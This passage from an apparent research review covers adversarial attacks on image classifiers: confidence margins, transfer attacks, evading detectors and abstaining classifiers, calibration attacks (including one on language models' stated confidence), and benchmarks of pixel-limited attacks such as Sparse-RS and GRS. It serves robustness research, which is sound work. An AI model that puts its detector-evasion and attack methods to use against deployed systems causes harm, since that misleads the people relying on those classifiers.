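A κ of 5 thus guarantees a confident error on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes and a lead of exactly 5 over the runner-up, the confidence can be anywhere from 12.9% to 99.3%, depending on how far behind the other labels are. To guarantee 99% confidence, an attacker has to set κ to about 6.8 for 10 classes and 11.5 for 1,000.

Values of κ also aren't comparable between networks. Defensive distillation inflates the logits so much that a lead of 40 in Carlini and Wagner's distilled network corresponds to a lead of only about 0.5 in their ordinary one.

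Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero for their main attacks, so the wrong label needed no minimum lead. These attacks include the pixel-limited one that changed 48 pixels on average to produce any wrong label on ImageNet. Their experiments don't show how many more pixels a confident error would require.

### Errors that carry over to other networks

Carlini and Wagner raised κ so that errors found on a substitute network would carry over to the real target. Two networks trained for the same task place their boundaries in slightly different positions, so an image just past one network's boundary may lie on the correct side of the other's. It seems plausible that an image further past the boundary would transfer more often.

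To test this, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half and trained one network on each part. They attacked the first network with values of κ from 0 to 40 and tested the resulting images on the second. The share that fooled the second network rose roughly linearly until κ reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network had undergone defensive distillation, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. They had already broken this defence by attacking it directly, and the transfer attack also broke it, without using the defended network's gradients.

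These leads are extreme. The absolute values of the average logits in their ordinary network add up to 5.8, so with those logits no label could lead another by more than 5.8. The networks in the transfer test may have had larger logits, but a κ of 20 or 40 probably requires far more certainty than they had on ordinary digits.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the size of the change. Raising κ can't reduce the smallest change the attack needs, and normally increases it. The images at κ = 40 may have transferred because the first network classified them with such high confidence, or simply because the attack had altered them more. Testing this would require comparing images with equally large changes but different confidence levels. The distinction hardly matters to a practical attacker, as long as the image still looks right to people.

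Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, found that raising κ helped only up to a point. Their attack splits the problem in two, keeping the change small and producing the wrong label, and alternates between the two parts. For each value of κ, they made 9,000 altered digits with this attack and 9,000 with Carlini and Wagner's, then tested them on a distilled network. Success was low for small κ and peaked at κ = 50, where nearly 98% of their own attacks worked with a typical target label. Beyond 50, success fell for both typical and difficult targets.

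Zhao and colleagues explain that at such values it becomes hard to produce the required lead even on the undefended network. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits the lead an attack can reach. More of the attacks probably failed on the undefended network and left no example to transfer, so the decline doesn't show that extremely confident examples transfer worse.

Both transfer experiments used attacks that limit the ℓ2 size of the change and can alter every pixel. An attack that can change only a few pixels presumably can't reach as large a lead, so the range of useful κ would be narrower. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's attack stopped at the first error, and its examples mostly failed to fool variants of the same network. If the pattern on MNIST holds for sparse changes, a version that continued to a larger lead should do better, but it would need more pixels or more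 queries.

### Testing detectors

A second reason to aim for confident errors is that some defences try to detect altered images rather than label them correctly. A detector may look for signs that an input lies near a decision boundary, such as low confidence or a label that changes when a little random noise is added. Minimum-distance attacks produce such inputs by design, so a detector can do very well against them and still miss an image that lies deeper inside the wrong class.

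Carlini and Wagner examined ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and bypassed all ten with attacks designed with the detector in mind. A detector therefore has to withstand attackers who know about it, and high confidence is only one of their tools. Biggio and Roli nevertheless say that Carlini and Wagner broke several recent defences by using maximum-confidence examples, and they take this as support for their own position.

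High-confidence examples can be easier to detect, though, because a larger lead usually requires a larger change to the image, which a detector that looks for unnatural pixels may catch more easily. A careful test would therefore cover a range of κ, just as a security evaluation curve covers a range of distances. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who proposes a defence should attack it directly and also show that high-confidence examples from an undefended network fail to transfer to it.

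### Classifiers that may decline to answer

The third reason applies to systems that abstain when they are unsure. Suppose a classifier gives a label only if its confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise passes the image to a person. An attack that flips the label at a confidence of 0.6 causes a delay but no wrong answer. To guarantee that the system accepts the wrong label, the attacker would need a κ of about 4.4 with 10 classes or 9.1 with 1,000. The confidence of LocSearchAdv's typical errors on ImageNet was far below the 0.9 threshold, although individual errors may have been much more confident.

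In 2018, researchers including Carlini and Goodfellow built this idea into a contest, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders submit a classifier that tells birds from bicycles and may abstain. Attackers can submit any image, with no limit on pixels or distance, as long as human judges agree that it clearly shows a bird or a bicycle. An attacker wins by finding an image that the classifier confidently gets wrong. To prevent defenders from winning by abstaining on everything, the classifier must correctly label at least 80% of a set of ordinary images.

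Under the contest rules, only confident mistakes count, and "confident" means that the classifier didn't abstain. Each defender sets the confidence threshold below which the classifier abstains, so an error at 60% confidence is a win for the attacker if the threshold is 55%.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele used abstention as a defence in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2020). Their network learns to become less certain as the change to an image grows, whereas ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give altered images their correct label with full confidence. The training target shifts from the true label for an unaltered image to an even split among all labels for one changed by the maximum amount. The network then rejects inputs below a confidence threshold, which the researchers set so that it keeps 99% of the ordinary images it classifies correctly.

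The network is meant to extend this behaviour to kinds of change that were not in its training. Stutz and colleagues trained it only on small changes to all pixels, and reported better robustness to larger changes and to attacks under other limits, including ℓ0. The attacker's objective matters when testing such a network, because an attack that stops as soon as the label flips will usually end below the confidence threshold, and the defence will appear to work whether or not confident errors exist nearby. Stutz and colleagues therefore used attacks that maximise the confidence in a wrong label.

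### Why benchmarks still count every flip

Despite these arguments, the most common measure of robustness, robust accuracy, does not depend on confidence. It is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly both unaltered and under every change within a given limit. Researchers estimate it by running strong attacks and counting an image as a failure if any of them makes the classifier mislabel it. Public rankings such as RobustBench use this method.

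Counting every misclassification is a stricter test than counting only the confident ones. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 ordinary images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 50 of those 90, 20 of them with confidence above 0.9. Its robust accuracy on the 100 images is at most 40%. A benchmark that counted only the confident errors would report 70%, even though the classifier gets 30 of those 70 images wrong. If a system always acts on the top label, a low-confidence error does as much harm as a confident one.

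Minimum-distance attacks can also provide much of what Biggio and Roli want from a security evaluation curve. If an attack finds the smallest label-changing distance for every image, a single run yields the whole curve, because the error rate at any distance limit is the share of images whose smallest distance falls within it. A perfect maximum-confidence attack would produce the same curve, since it can change an image's label within a limit exactly when that smallest distance is within the limit. Unlike a minimum-distance attack, it keeps raising the wrong label's confidence after the label changes, which matters if the defender can move a threshold, reject inputs or use a different network from the one the attacker studied.

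In practice, robustness tests differ from maximum-confidence attacks more in scoring than in method. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack in these tests, raises the loss step by step within a fixed limit, much as a maximum-confidence attack does. Many of the errors it causes may well be confident ones, but the benchmark records only whether the label changed, not how confident the model was.

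Attacks that maximize confidence have therefore become standard for testing defences that detect or abstain, because the test is too easy without them. They haven't become standard for measuring accuracy under attack, and there is little reason they should. Still, reporting the confidence of the errors alongside robust accuracy would take almost no extra work, and would let readers see whether a rejection threshold could have caught them.

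### Attacks on confidence itself

An attacker may also change only the confidence and keep the label the same. For example, a classifier might be right on 80 of 100 images and give most of its 20 errors a confidence below 0.9, so that a threshold of 0.9 filters them out. If an attacker raises the confidence of those errors to 0.99, accuracy stays at 80%, but the errors now pass the threshold. An attacker can also lower the confidence of correct answers until the system sends nearly every image to a person.

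In *Calibration Attacks* (2024), Obadinma, Zhu and Guo made classifiers overconfident or underconfident without changing their labels. Another version of the attack tries to maximize the mismatch between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Robust accuracy doesn't measure these effects because the labels stay the same. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, presented in 2025, Emde, Pinto and colleagues derived bounds on how much an attacker who can make only a limited change can worsen calibration. Obadinma and Zhu extended the attacks to language models that state their confidence in words or numbers in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025). They found that altered prompts could distort these statements and often changed the answers too.

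Uncertainty can also help a defender find an attack. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) presents a detector that examines a batch of recent inputs instead of a single image. It compares the batch with images known to be clean, measuring how widely the classifier's deep features are spread across the batch and how each image's features vary when the detector adds slight random noise to it. To decide whether the difference is too large to be chance, the detector repeatedly shuffles the clean and new images together, splits them at random and recalculates the difference. The researchers set the threshold so that a clean batch raises a false alarm about 5% of the time.

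They also tested the detector on pixel-limited attacks, using Sparse-PGD on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels, or about 1% to 10% of the image. With batches of 50 altered images, the detector flagged the attack essentially every time at all four budgets. Changes to a few pixels are evidently no harder for it to detect than faint changes to all of them.

The result applies to batches containing only successful attacks. In a separate test with faint changes to every pixel, Zhou and colleagues mixed clean images into the batch. The detector raised the alarm 90% of the time when 30 of the 50 images were clean, but only 35% of the time when 40 were clean. The measurement of spread alone did better with 40 clean images, at 78%. An attacker who submits one altered image among many ordinary ones would probably go unnoticed. The detector also responds to any change in the kind of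 images it receives, so an alarm doesn't prove an attack.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who know the detector and try to cause errors while keeping its measurements normal. Detection fell from 100% to 82% with batches of ten images, but was 100% with batches of 30. Detection based on the measurement of spread alone fell much further, from 100% to 19% with batches of ten. Each attack targeted the measurement it was tested on, so the two sets of figures come from different altered images. These informed attackers could change every pixel, but only slightly. The sparse attacks were made without knowledge of the detector, so its near-perfect detection rate against them is a weaker result than it appears.

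USAD is based on Zhou and colleagues' expectation that adversarial examples lie near the classifier's boundaries and react strongly to noise. That describes minimum-distance examples well, but an attacker who demands a large lead tries to move the image away from the boundary. The sparse tests varied the number of pixels but not the size of the lead, so they don't show whether confident few-pixel errors would be harder to detect. Such errors might react less to noise, or they might stand out more because the attacker had to change the image more.

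## Comparisons of pixel-limited attacks from 2016 to 2026

LocSearchAdv and the one-pixel attack searched for pixels by trial and error. Later attacks used gradients, random search or both, and researchers began to compare several attacks on the same networks with the same pixel budget. In the most recent of these tests, from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), an undefended CIFAR-10 network classified about 6% of the images correctly when the attacker could change five pixels, and 0.1% with ten. The tests also showed that gradients, which work well for small changes to every pixel, poorly predict the effect of changing one pixel completely.

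### Starting with every pixel

Carlini and Wagner's pixel-limited attack of 2016 is a white-box attack that works backwards. It first allows changes to the whole image and then takes pixels away:

1. Run their ℓ2 attack, which looks for a small change that produces the wrong label.
2. For each pixel that may still change, multiply its change by the gradient at the altered image. The product estimates how much the pixel contributes to the error.
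3. Freeze the pixel that contributes least at its original value.
4. Repeat with the remaining pixels until the ℓ2 attack fails, and return the last image that worked.

The attack has no fixed pixel budget and tries to change as few pixels as it can. It never unfreezes a pixel, so a bad choice in an early round is permanent.

SparseFool, a white-box attack that Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard published in 2019, treats the boundary between two labels as flat near the image. If the boundary were flat, the smallest total change that crosses it would be easy to find. The attacker would push the colour value with the steepest slope to the end of its range, then the next steepest, until the image crossed the boundary, leaving most values unchanged. Real boundaries curve, so the attack repeats the calculation several times. Croce and Hein point out that SparseFool minimises the sum of the absolute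 changes (the ℓ1 norm), which avoids searching over sets of pixels but limits the number of changed pixels only indirectly. Zhong and Liu (2024) observe in *Sparse-PGD* that SparseFool becomes much weaker if its changes have to fit a fixed pixel budget.

### CornerSearch and PGD₀

Croce and Hein proposed two attacks in 2019. One of them, CornerSearch, uses the network's logits but not its gradients. It first tries eight colours on every pixel, one pixel at a time. These colours are the corners of the colour cube, where red, green and blue are each at their minimum or maximum. For every possible wrong label, it then ranks these one-pixel changes by how far they move the network's output towards that label.

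If no single pixel is enough, the attack combines changes from the top 100 of each ranking. It draws them at random, with a probability of 1.99% for the highest-ranked change and 0.01% for the lowest. It tries 1,000 combinations of two pixels for each label, then 1,000 of three, and continues until it reaches 50 pixels or causes an error. Unlike LocSearchAdv, it doesn't build on its earlier choices, so a bad choice can't affect later ones. But the first stage alone takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 on an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels.

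The second attack, PGD₀, adapts projected gradient descent to a pixel budget. After each gradient step, it keeps the k pixels that changed most and resets the others.

Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with earlier attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. An attack succeeded if it made the network assign any wrong label to an image it had classified correctly. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. The Pointwise Attack starts from a heavily altered image and restores pixels as long as the label stays wrong.

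| Attack | Access | Success | Mean pixels | Median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | White-box | 100% | 54.5 | 47 |
| Carlini and Wagner | White-box | 100% | 16.55 | 11 |
| SparseFool | White-box | 100% | 16.10 | 12 |
| Pointwise Attack | Black-box | 100% | 4.63 | 3 |
| CornerSearch | Logits | 99.56% | 2.75 | 2 |
| LocSearchAdv (copied figures) | Black-box | 97.32% | 38.4 | not given |

Croce and Hein did not run LocSearchAdv, because neither its code nor its networks were available. They took its figures from the original paper and ran the other attacks on a newly trained network of the same design. The 97.32% is the share of correctly classified images that the attack caused the network to misclassify, which follows from the original error rates.

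The comparison is still between attacks on different networks. LocSearchAdv's design also put it at a disadvantage, since it adds five pixels at a time, never removes any and mostly makes moderate colour changes. It very probably needs more pixels than CornerSearch, but the difference between 38.4 and 2.75 does not measure how many more.

Croce and Hein write that their sampling beats sophisticated evolutionary algorithms, but they did not test the one-pixel attack by Su and colleagues, an evolutionary attack that they cite.

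Average pixel counts can be misleading on larger images. Croce and Hein used a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and tested attacks on the 89 images, out of 100, that the network classified correctly. SparseFool succeeded on all of them, changing a mean of 143.2 pixels and a median of 101. CornerSearch, limited to 1,000 pixels, succeeded on 93.26%, with a mean of 106.7 and a median of 50. However, CornerSearch's mean excludes the six images on which it failed, and counting each of those as 1,000 pixels would raise it to about 167, above SparseFool's. The median is a fairer guide here because a few difficult images hardly affect it. With a limit of 100 pixels, CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0% of the images, SparseFool on 49.4% and PGD₀ on 39.3%. SparseFool was about 55 times faster than CornerSearch.

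Croce and Hein also measured how much weaker the attacks become when the changes must be hard to see. Under this restriction, a pixel may change only in brightness, and by less where its surroundings are uniform. CornerSearch reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2.2% when it could change ten pixels without the restriction. The best restricted attack could change 100 pixels but reduced accuracy only to 27.6%.

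### Sparse-RS

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, replaced the exhaustive first stage with a random search. Their attack needs the network's scores but no gradients:

1. Pick k pixels at random and give each a random corner colour.
2. Restore some of them and change an equal number of new pixels, again with random corner colours.
3. Run the image through the network. Keep the new version if the loss has fallen, and otherwise return to the previous one.
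4. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on, until the label is wrong or the query limit runs out.

The attack uses its full pixel budget from the start, whereas CornerSearch begins with one pixel and adds more only when needed. For untargeted attacks, the loss is the margin, and the search stops when the margin becomes negative.

On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on 500 images, changing at most 50 pixels in each (about 0.1% of the image) with a limit of 10,000 queries. A VGG network misclassified 98.2% of the attacked images and a ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8%. PGD₀ reached 87.0% and 81.2% with full access to the gradients. CornerSearch reached 82.0% and 72.0%, but on only 100 images and with 600,000 queries. All these rates include images the networks already misclassified before the attack. When Sparse-RS could change 150 pixels, it fooled the VGG network on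 every image, with an average of 171 queries and a median of 25.

Random search can be this fast because it doesn't have to find the best pixels. The extended version of *Sparse-RS* (2020) derives the expected number of queries for a simple linear classifier whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and any ten of the 1,000 most useful ones would be enough. Swapping one input at a time and keeping only improvements takes about 295 queries on average, while estimating the usefulness of every input first would take around 10,000. Deep networks aren't linear, so this example illustrates why random search works but doesn't predict how many queries it needs to attack one.

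Croce and colleagues say that most earlier black-box attacks of this kind, including LocSearchAdv, were designed to keep the change small rather than to save queries. They also say that only CornerSearch and the attack by Zhao and colleagues scale to ImageNet. This must be a judgement about efficiency, because Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan did attack ImageNet networks with LocSearchAdv. Croce and colleagues' ℓ0 results include neither LocSearchAdv nor the one-pixel attack.

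Sparse-RS also exposed weaknesses in two MNIST classifiers that had seemed robust. Their gradients require too much computation, so the original tests relied on black-box attacks. With 12 pixels, the Pointwise Attack had raised their error rates to 31% and 23%. Sparse-RS raised them to 55% and 51%, though on only 100 images.

A variant of the attack must put all its changes into one square patch, but can choose the patch's position and contents. On VGG, a patch of 20 by 20 pixels succeeded on 87.8% of the images within 10,000 queries. Scattered changes succeeded almost every time with only 50 pixels, an eighth of the patch's 400, so choosing separate pixels helped more here than altering a larger area.

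### Sparse-PGD, σ-zero and GreedyPixel

Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD is a white-box attack that alters at most k pixels. It combines a colour change for every pixel with a binary mask that selects which pixels to alter. A binary mask is hard to optimize with gradients, so the attack gives each pixel a continuous score. Gradient steps adjust the scores and the colours, and the k pixels with the highest scores form the mask. If the mask stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores.

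The attack has two versions. One updates the colours of only the pixels in the current mask, so every colour step matches the image given to the network. The other updates the colours of all pixels, so a pixel that enters the mask later already has a promising colour. Zhong and Liu found that the two versions succeed on different images. They combined both with Sparse-RS to form sparse-AutoAttack, which runs each attack for 10,000 iterations and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) calls this ensemble the most powerful sparse attack.

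With a limit of 20 pixels per image on the full CIFAR-10 test set, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS each reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-18 from 93.9% to zero. PGD₀ left 0.4% of the images correctly classified, CornerSearch 1.2% (on 1,000 images) and SparseFool 17.5%. This test is too easy to distinguish the strongest attacks, so later comparisons use fewer pixels or adversarially trained networks.

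*σ-zero* (2024) presents a white-box attack that searches for the fewest changed entries that cause an error, instead of working within a budget. It replaces the count of changed entries with a smooth approximation, in which a change of size d contributes d²/(d² + σ). With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Gradient descent can therefore lower the count by shrinking small changes to zero. The attack first looks for a change that causes an error, then reduces the count, and switches back whenever the label becomes correct again.

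*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a black-box attack that ranks pixels using the gradients of a substitute network, then goes through them one by one. For each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of extreme colour changes on the target model and keeps the best one if it lowers the margin. The attack stops when the margin turns negative.

Wang and colleagues report that GreedyPixel had a success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10 with an average of 318 queries, compared with 98.7% and 367 queries for BruSLe. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the rates were 99.9% for GreedyPixel and 98.0% for BruSLe. However, BruSLe could change only 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet, while GreedyPixel had no pixel limit, only a limit of 20,000 queries. GreedyPixel uses eight queries per pixel, so it tried an average of about 40 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 122 on ImageNet, and may have changed most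 of them. The results don't show which attack is better at an equal pixel budget. Wang and colleagues did not test the one-pixel attack, which they say BruSLe had already surpassed.

### Why gradients misjudge a full pixel change

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change. Suppose a colour value of 0 can rise to 1, and raising it by t changes the margin by −0.4t + 0.5t². The slope at 0 is −0.4. For a rise of 0.01, the gradient predicts a change of −0.004, close to the true change of −0.00395. For a rise of 1, it predicts −0.4, but the true change is +0.1, which makes the network more certain of the right answer.

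FGSM and similar attacks move each pixel only slightly, so the error in each prediction stays small. A pixel-limited attack usually moves a pixel as far as it can. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a bound on the error for one pixel:

|Δm − ⟨g, v⟩| ≤ λC/2

Δm is the true change in the margin, and ⟨g, v⟩ is the change that the gradient g predicts for a colour change v. C is the number of colour values per pixel, and λ measures how fast the gradient can change as the pixel's colour changes. In the example, λ and C are both 1, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the size of the error. A prediction is safe only if it is larger than the bound.

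The researchers measured how often gradients mislead in practice, which the bound doesn't establish. They ran a search on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and 5 ImageNet networks, stopped it before step 1,000, and compared the margin changes predicted by the gradient with the true changes for single pixels. On nine CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28. On the ImageNet networks, it was between −0.21 and 0.04. The highest-ranked pixels could be the worst choices. On one ImageNet network, the gradient predicted that changing the top 0.1% of unchanged pixels would lower the margin by an average of 0.079 per pixel, but changing them raised it by 0.053. These measurements cover only images that the search had not yet broken, and gradients may be more reliable on easier ones.

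Earlier tests had already given signs that using only gradient-based attacks could make a network seem more robust than it was. In 2019, Croce and Hein attacked an MNIST network that had been adversarially trained against small changes to all pixels. At a budget of 15 pixels, the network still classified 96% of the images correctly under SparseFool and 60% under PGD₀, which both use gradients, but none under CornerSearch, which does not.

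The same thing happened on a larger scale with networks trained against Sparse-PGD. Zhong and Liu trained two of these networks, sAT with ordinary adversarial training and sTRADES with a variant that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images. In the 2026 tests with 20 pixels, sAT still classified 75% of images correctly under the two versions of Sparse-PGD, and sTRADES classified 80 to 84% correctly. Under Sparse-RS, accuracy was only 35% for sAT and 61% for sTRADES.

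Training against Sparse-PGD favours networks that survive the changes it finds, whether because they are robust or because their gradients lead the attack to the wrong pixels. Both seem to have happened here. On sAT and sTRADES, the gradient's ranking of pixels correlated negatively with their true effects, so following it was worse than choosing at random. Sparse-PGD also accepts every step, whether or not it lowers the margin. Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients and rejects every change that fails to lower the loss. It still left many more images correctly classified on these two networks than on the others, so part of their robustness is genuine.

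### Gradient-guided Random Search

The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses gradients to suggest changes and the network's actual output to decide whether to keep them. Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) is a white-box attack that starts with k random pixels and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current altered image.
2. Score every unaltered pixel by how much the gradient predicts it could lower the margin, and every altered pixel by how much it seems to contribute already.
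3. Draw some unaltered pixels to add and the same number of altered pixels to drop. High scores make a pixel more likely to enter, and low ones make it more likely to leave.
4. Give each new pixel the corner colour that the signs of the gradient suggest.
5. Run the image through the network. Keep the change if the margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
6. After a rejected change, set those pixels aside until the attack has accepted another change or run short of pixels to try.

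The attack relies more on the scores when dropping pixels than when adding them. A new pixel whose score is three standard deviations above the average is only 2.1 times as likely to be added as an average one, while an altered pixel whose score marks it as useless by the same margin is 20 times as likely to be dropped. The attack treats the scores differently because those for dropping are more reliable. On the four ImageNet networks with adversarial training, the rank correlation between score and true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for dropping a pixel and only 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one. Carlini and Wagner's attack chooses which pixels to freeze using almost the same score as the one for dropping, so it used gradients for the decision where they now appear to be more useful.

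Gradients are also more useful for choosing a pixel's colour than for finding the pixel. The gradient signs gave the best of the eight corner colours in 26 to 36% of cases on the nine CIFAR-10 networks and in 15 to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for a random guess.

Rejecting bad changes matters far more to GRS than how it chooses colours or pixels. Making GRS accept every change left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more of the images correctly classified. Replacing the suggested colours with random ones in an earlier version of the attack reduced its success by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing pixels uniformly reduced it by 0.5 to 1.3. The paper suggests why with the example of a CIFAR-10 image that has 50 helpful pixels, where the attacker may change 20 pixels and at least 10 of them must be helpful. An attack that has no information and accepts every change would succeed at most about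 once in 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements would need about 300 steps.

### How GRS compares with the ensemble

The main comparison covers 12 CIFAR-10 networks and 5 ImageNet networks. The undefended CIFAR-10 network was tested at budgets of 5 and 10 pixels, the other CIFAR-10 networks at 20 and the ImageNet networks at 50. Each attack had 10,000 iterations or queries on 1,000 or 2,000 images. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. XCiT is an image transformer.

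| Network | Pixels | Better Sparse-PGD version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ changes (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 changes (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
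| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, XCiT trained against ℓ∞ changes | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

GRS was stronger than the ensemble, or within one percentage point of it, in 17 of the 18 settings. It was significantly stronger in 8, significantly weaker in 1 (the Sehwag network), and not clearly different in the other 9. A one-point gap can be large in relative terms when few images are still classified correctly. On the undefended ResNet-50, GRS left 33 of 1,000 images correctly classified, over a quarter more than the ensemble's 26. The overall result still favours GRS. Across all CIFAR-10 configurations, it succeeded on 455 images where the ensemble failed, and the ensemble succeeded on 263 where GRS failed.

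A GRS step takes as much computation as a Sparse-PGD step. On an image that no attack breaks, the full ensemble needs more than twice as much computation as GRS. In timed runs on CIFAR-10, GRS was 3.7 to 5.0 times faster, but those times are for running all three members of the ensemble on every image. In normal use, the later attacks run only on images that the earlier ones failed to break, so GRS probably saves less on easy images.

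The researchers chose the settings of GRS using different images from those in the final tests, but some of the same networks. The three settings they chose on two ImageNet networks also improved results on the other three networks by 0.9 to 1.6 points, so the advantage does not seem to depend on the first two.

The same tests included three other attacks. The nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes still classified 15 to 30% of the images correctly under PGD₀, 19 to 37% under σ-zero and 48 to 69% under GreedyPixel. The test conditions put σ-zero and GreedyPixel at a disadvantage. σ-zero minimises the number of changed colour values, but the test counted pixels. The researchers cut GreedyPixel's list to the first k pixels, so a pixel that didn't help used up part of the budget without changing anything. Even so, σ-zero was about as strong as GRS on two of the ImageNet networks.

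Even the strongest attack fails on some images where a weaker one succeeds. XCiT still classified 26.4% of images correctly under GRS and 28.4% under the ensemble, but only 23.4% withstood both. Robust accuracy measured with any of these attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a lower bound requires a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee.

### What sparse adversarial training has achieved

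Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network on images altered by PGD₀. The network still classified 46.0% of test images correctly when CornerSearch changed ten pixels, compared with 2.2% for ordinary training and 13.8% for training against ℓ2 changes. Stronger attacks later made such training look much less successful. Zhong and Liu tested two networks trained with PGD₀ at a budget of 20 pixels. The networks classified 56.0% and 61.1% of images correctly under PGD₀ but only 2.4% and 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack, so they had mostly learned to withstand the attack used in training.

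Training with Sparse-PGD worked better, although it had a milder form of the same problem. Under sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels, sAT still classified 36.2% of the images correctly and sTRADES 61.7%. The next best network in that test, trained against ℓ1 changes, reached 16.9%. Ordinary accuracy fell moderately, from 93.9% for the undefended network to 89.8% for sTRADES.

The 2026 tests on 2,000 images confirmed these results fairly closely, and GRS lowered the figure for sTRADES to 58.0%. sTRADES still classified more than half of the images correctly after 20 pixels had changed to any colour, a real advance on the earlier networks, which all misclassified more than four fifths. But the protection weakens quickly as more pixels change. Under the strongest single attack for each number of pixels, sAT classified 71.2% of the images correctly with 5 changed pixels, 57.3% with 10, 45.9% with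 15 and 19.5% with 30. Its training had allowed up to 120 changed pixels, so these results are further evidence that Sparse-PGD did not find the most damaging changes during training.

This training is also slow, because the attack runs for 20 iterations on every batch of images. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* investigates faster versions for pixel-limited changes. With fast methods, the network can learn to resist only the weak attack used in training, as happened with PGD₀.

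*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared two attacks that limit the total change and found that they generally had to alter more of the image after adversarial training. The paper interprets this as a sign that such training helps particularly against sparse changes. But neither attack is designed to minimise the number of altered entries, so one that is might still find a sparse change.

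### Success without confidence

In all these comparisons, an attack succeeds once the margin is negative, even if the wrong label scores only slightly higher than the correct one. Sparse-RS, Sparse-PGD, GreedyPixel and GRS all stop at that point. Changing a full pixel is a large step, so the last change may push the margin further below zero, but none of the attacks optimizes for this.

These comparisons mainly report success rates, robust accuracy, numbers of pixels, queries and running times. Wang and colleagues add two measures of how visible the changes are. None of the comparisons includes the network's confidence in its errors, although Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan in 2016 and Su and colleagues in 2017 published an average confidence with their success rates. The later tests are much stronger, but they don't show how many errors would pass a confidence threshold of 0.9, even when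 changing ten pixels leaves an undefended network with 0.1% of its images correct.

To find out, researchers could let Sparse-RS or GRS continue after the first misclassification. The pixel budget could stay the same, because both attacks use all of it from the first step. For targeted attacks, Sparse-RS already uses a loss that falls as the target label's probability rises, so it would need only a new stopping rule, such as reaching a lead of κ or a fixed probability. Researchers would then count how many images meet that rule at each pixel budget.

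## Theory: why a few pixels can be enough and what can be guaranteed

Benchmarks show that changing ten pixels is nearly always enough to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network, but they don't explain why, and they can't prove that an image is safe. Theoretical explanations are partial, and several allow pixel values that no real image could have. Safety guarantees are better established, but they typically cover only about 4 to 16 changed pixels.

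### Many small changes or a few large ones

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* traces the problem to linearity. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. A step like FGSM's, which moves every input by ε in the most damaging direction, then changes the score by

ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. No single input moves by more than ε, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes of that size. A linear one adds them up.

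If a score is a weighted sum of 1,024 inputs between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, moving every input by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score increases it by about 3.2. If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only about 0.1.

A pixel-limited attacker can move an input across its full range, which shifts the score by 0.1, so about 32 such changes match the first attack's shift of 3.2. Each changed input must start at the end of the range that allows the full move. An input at 0.5 can move by only 0.5, so if all the inputs start at 0.5, the attacker needs to change about 64.

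With these equal weights, fully changing 32 inputs shifts the score by 3.2 whether the image has 1,024 inputs or a million. So the argument that larger images are easier to attack doesn't apply when the number of pixels that can be changed is fixed.

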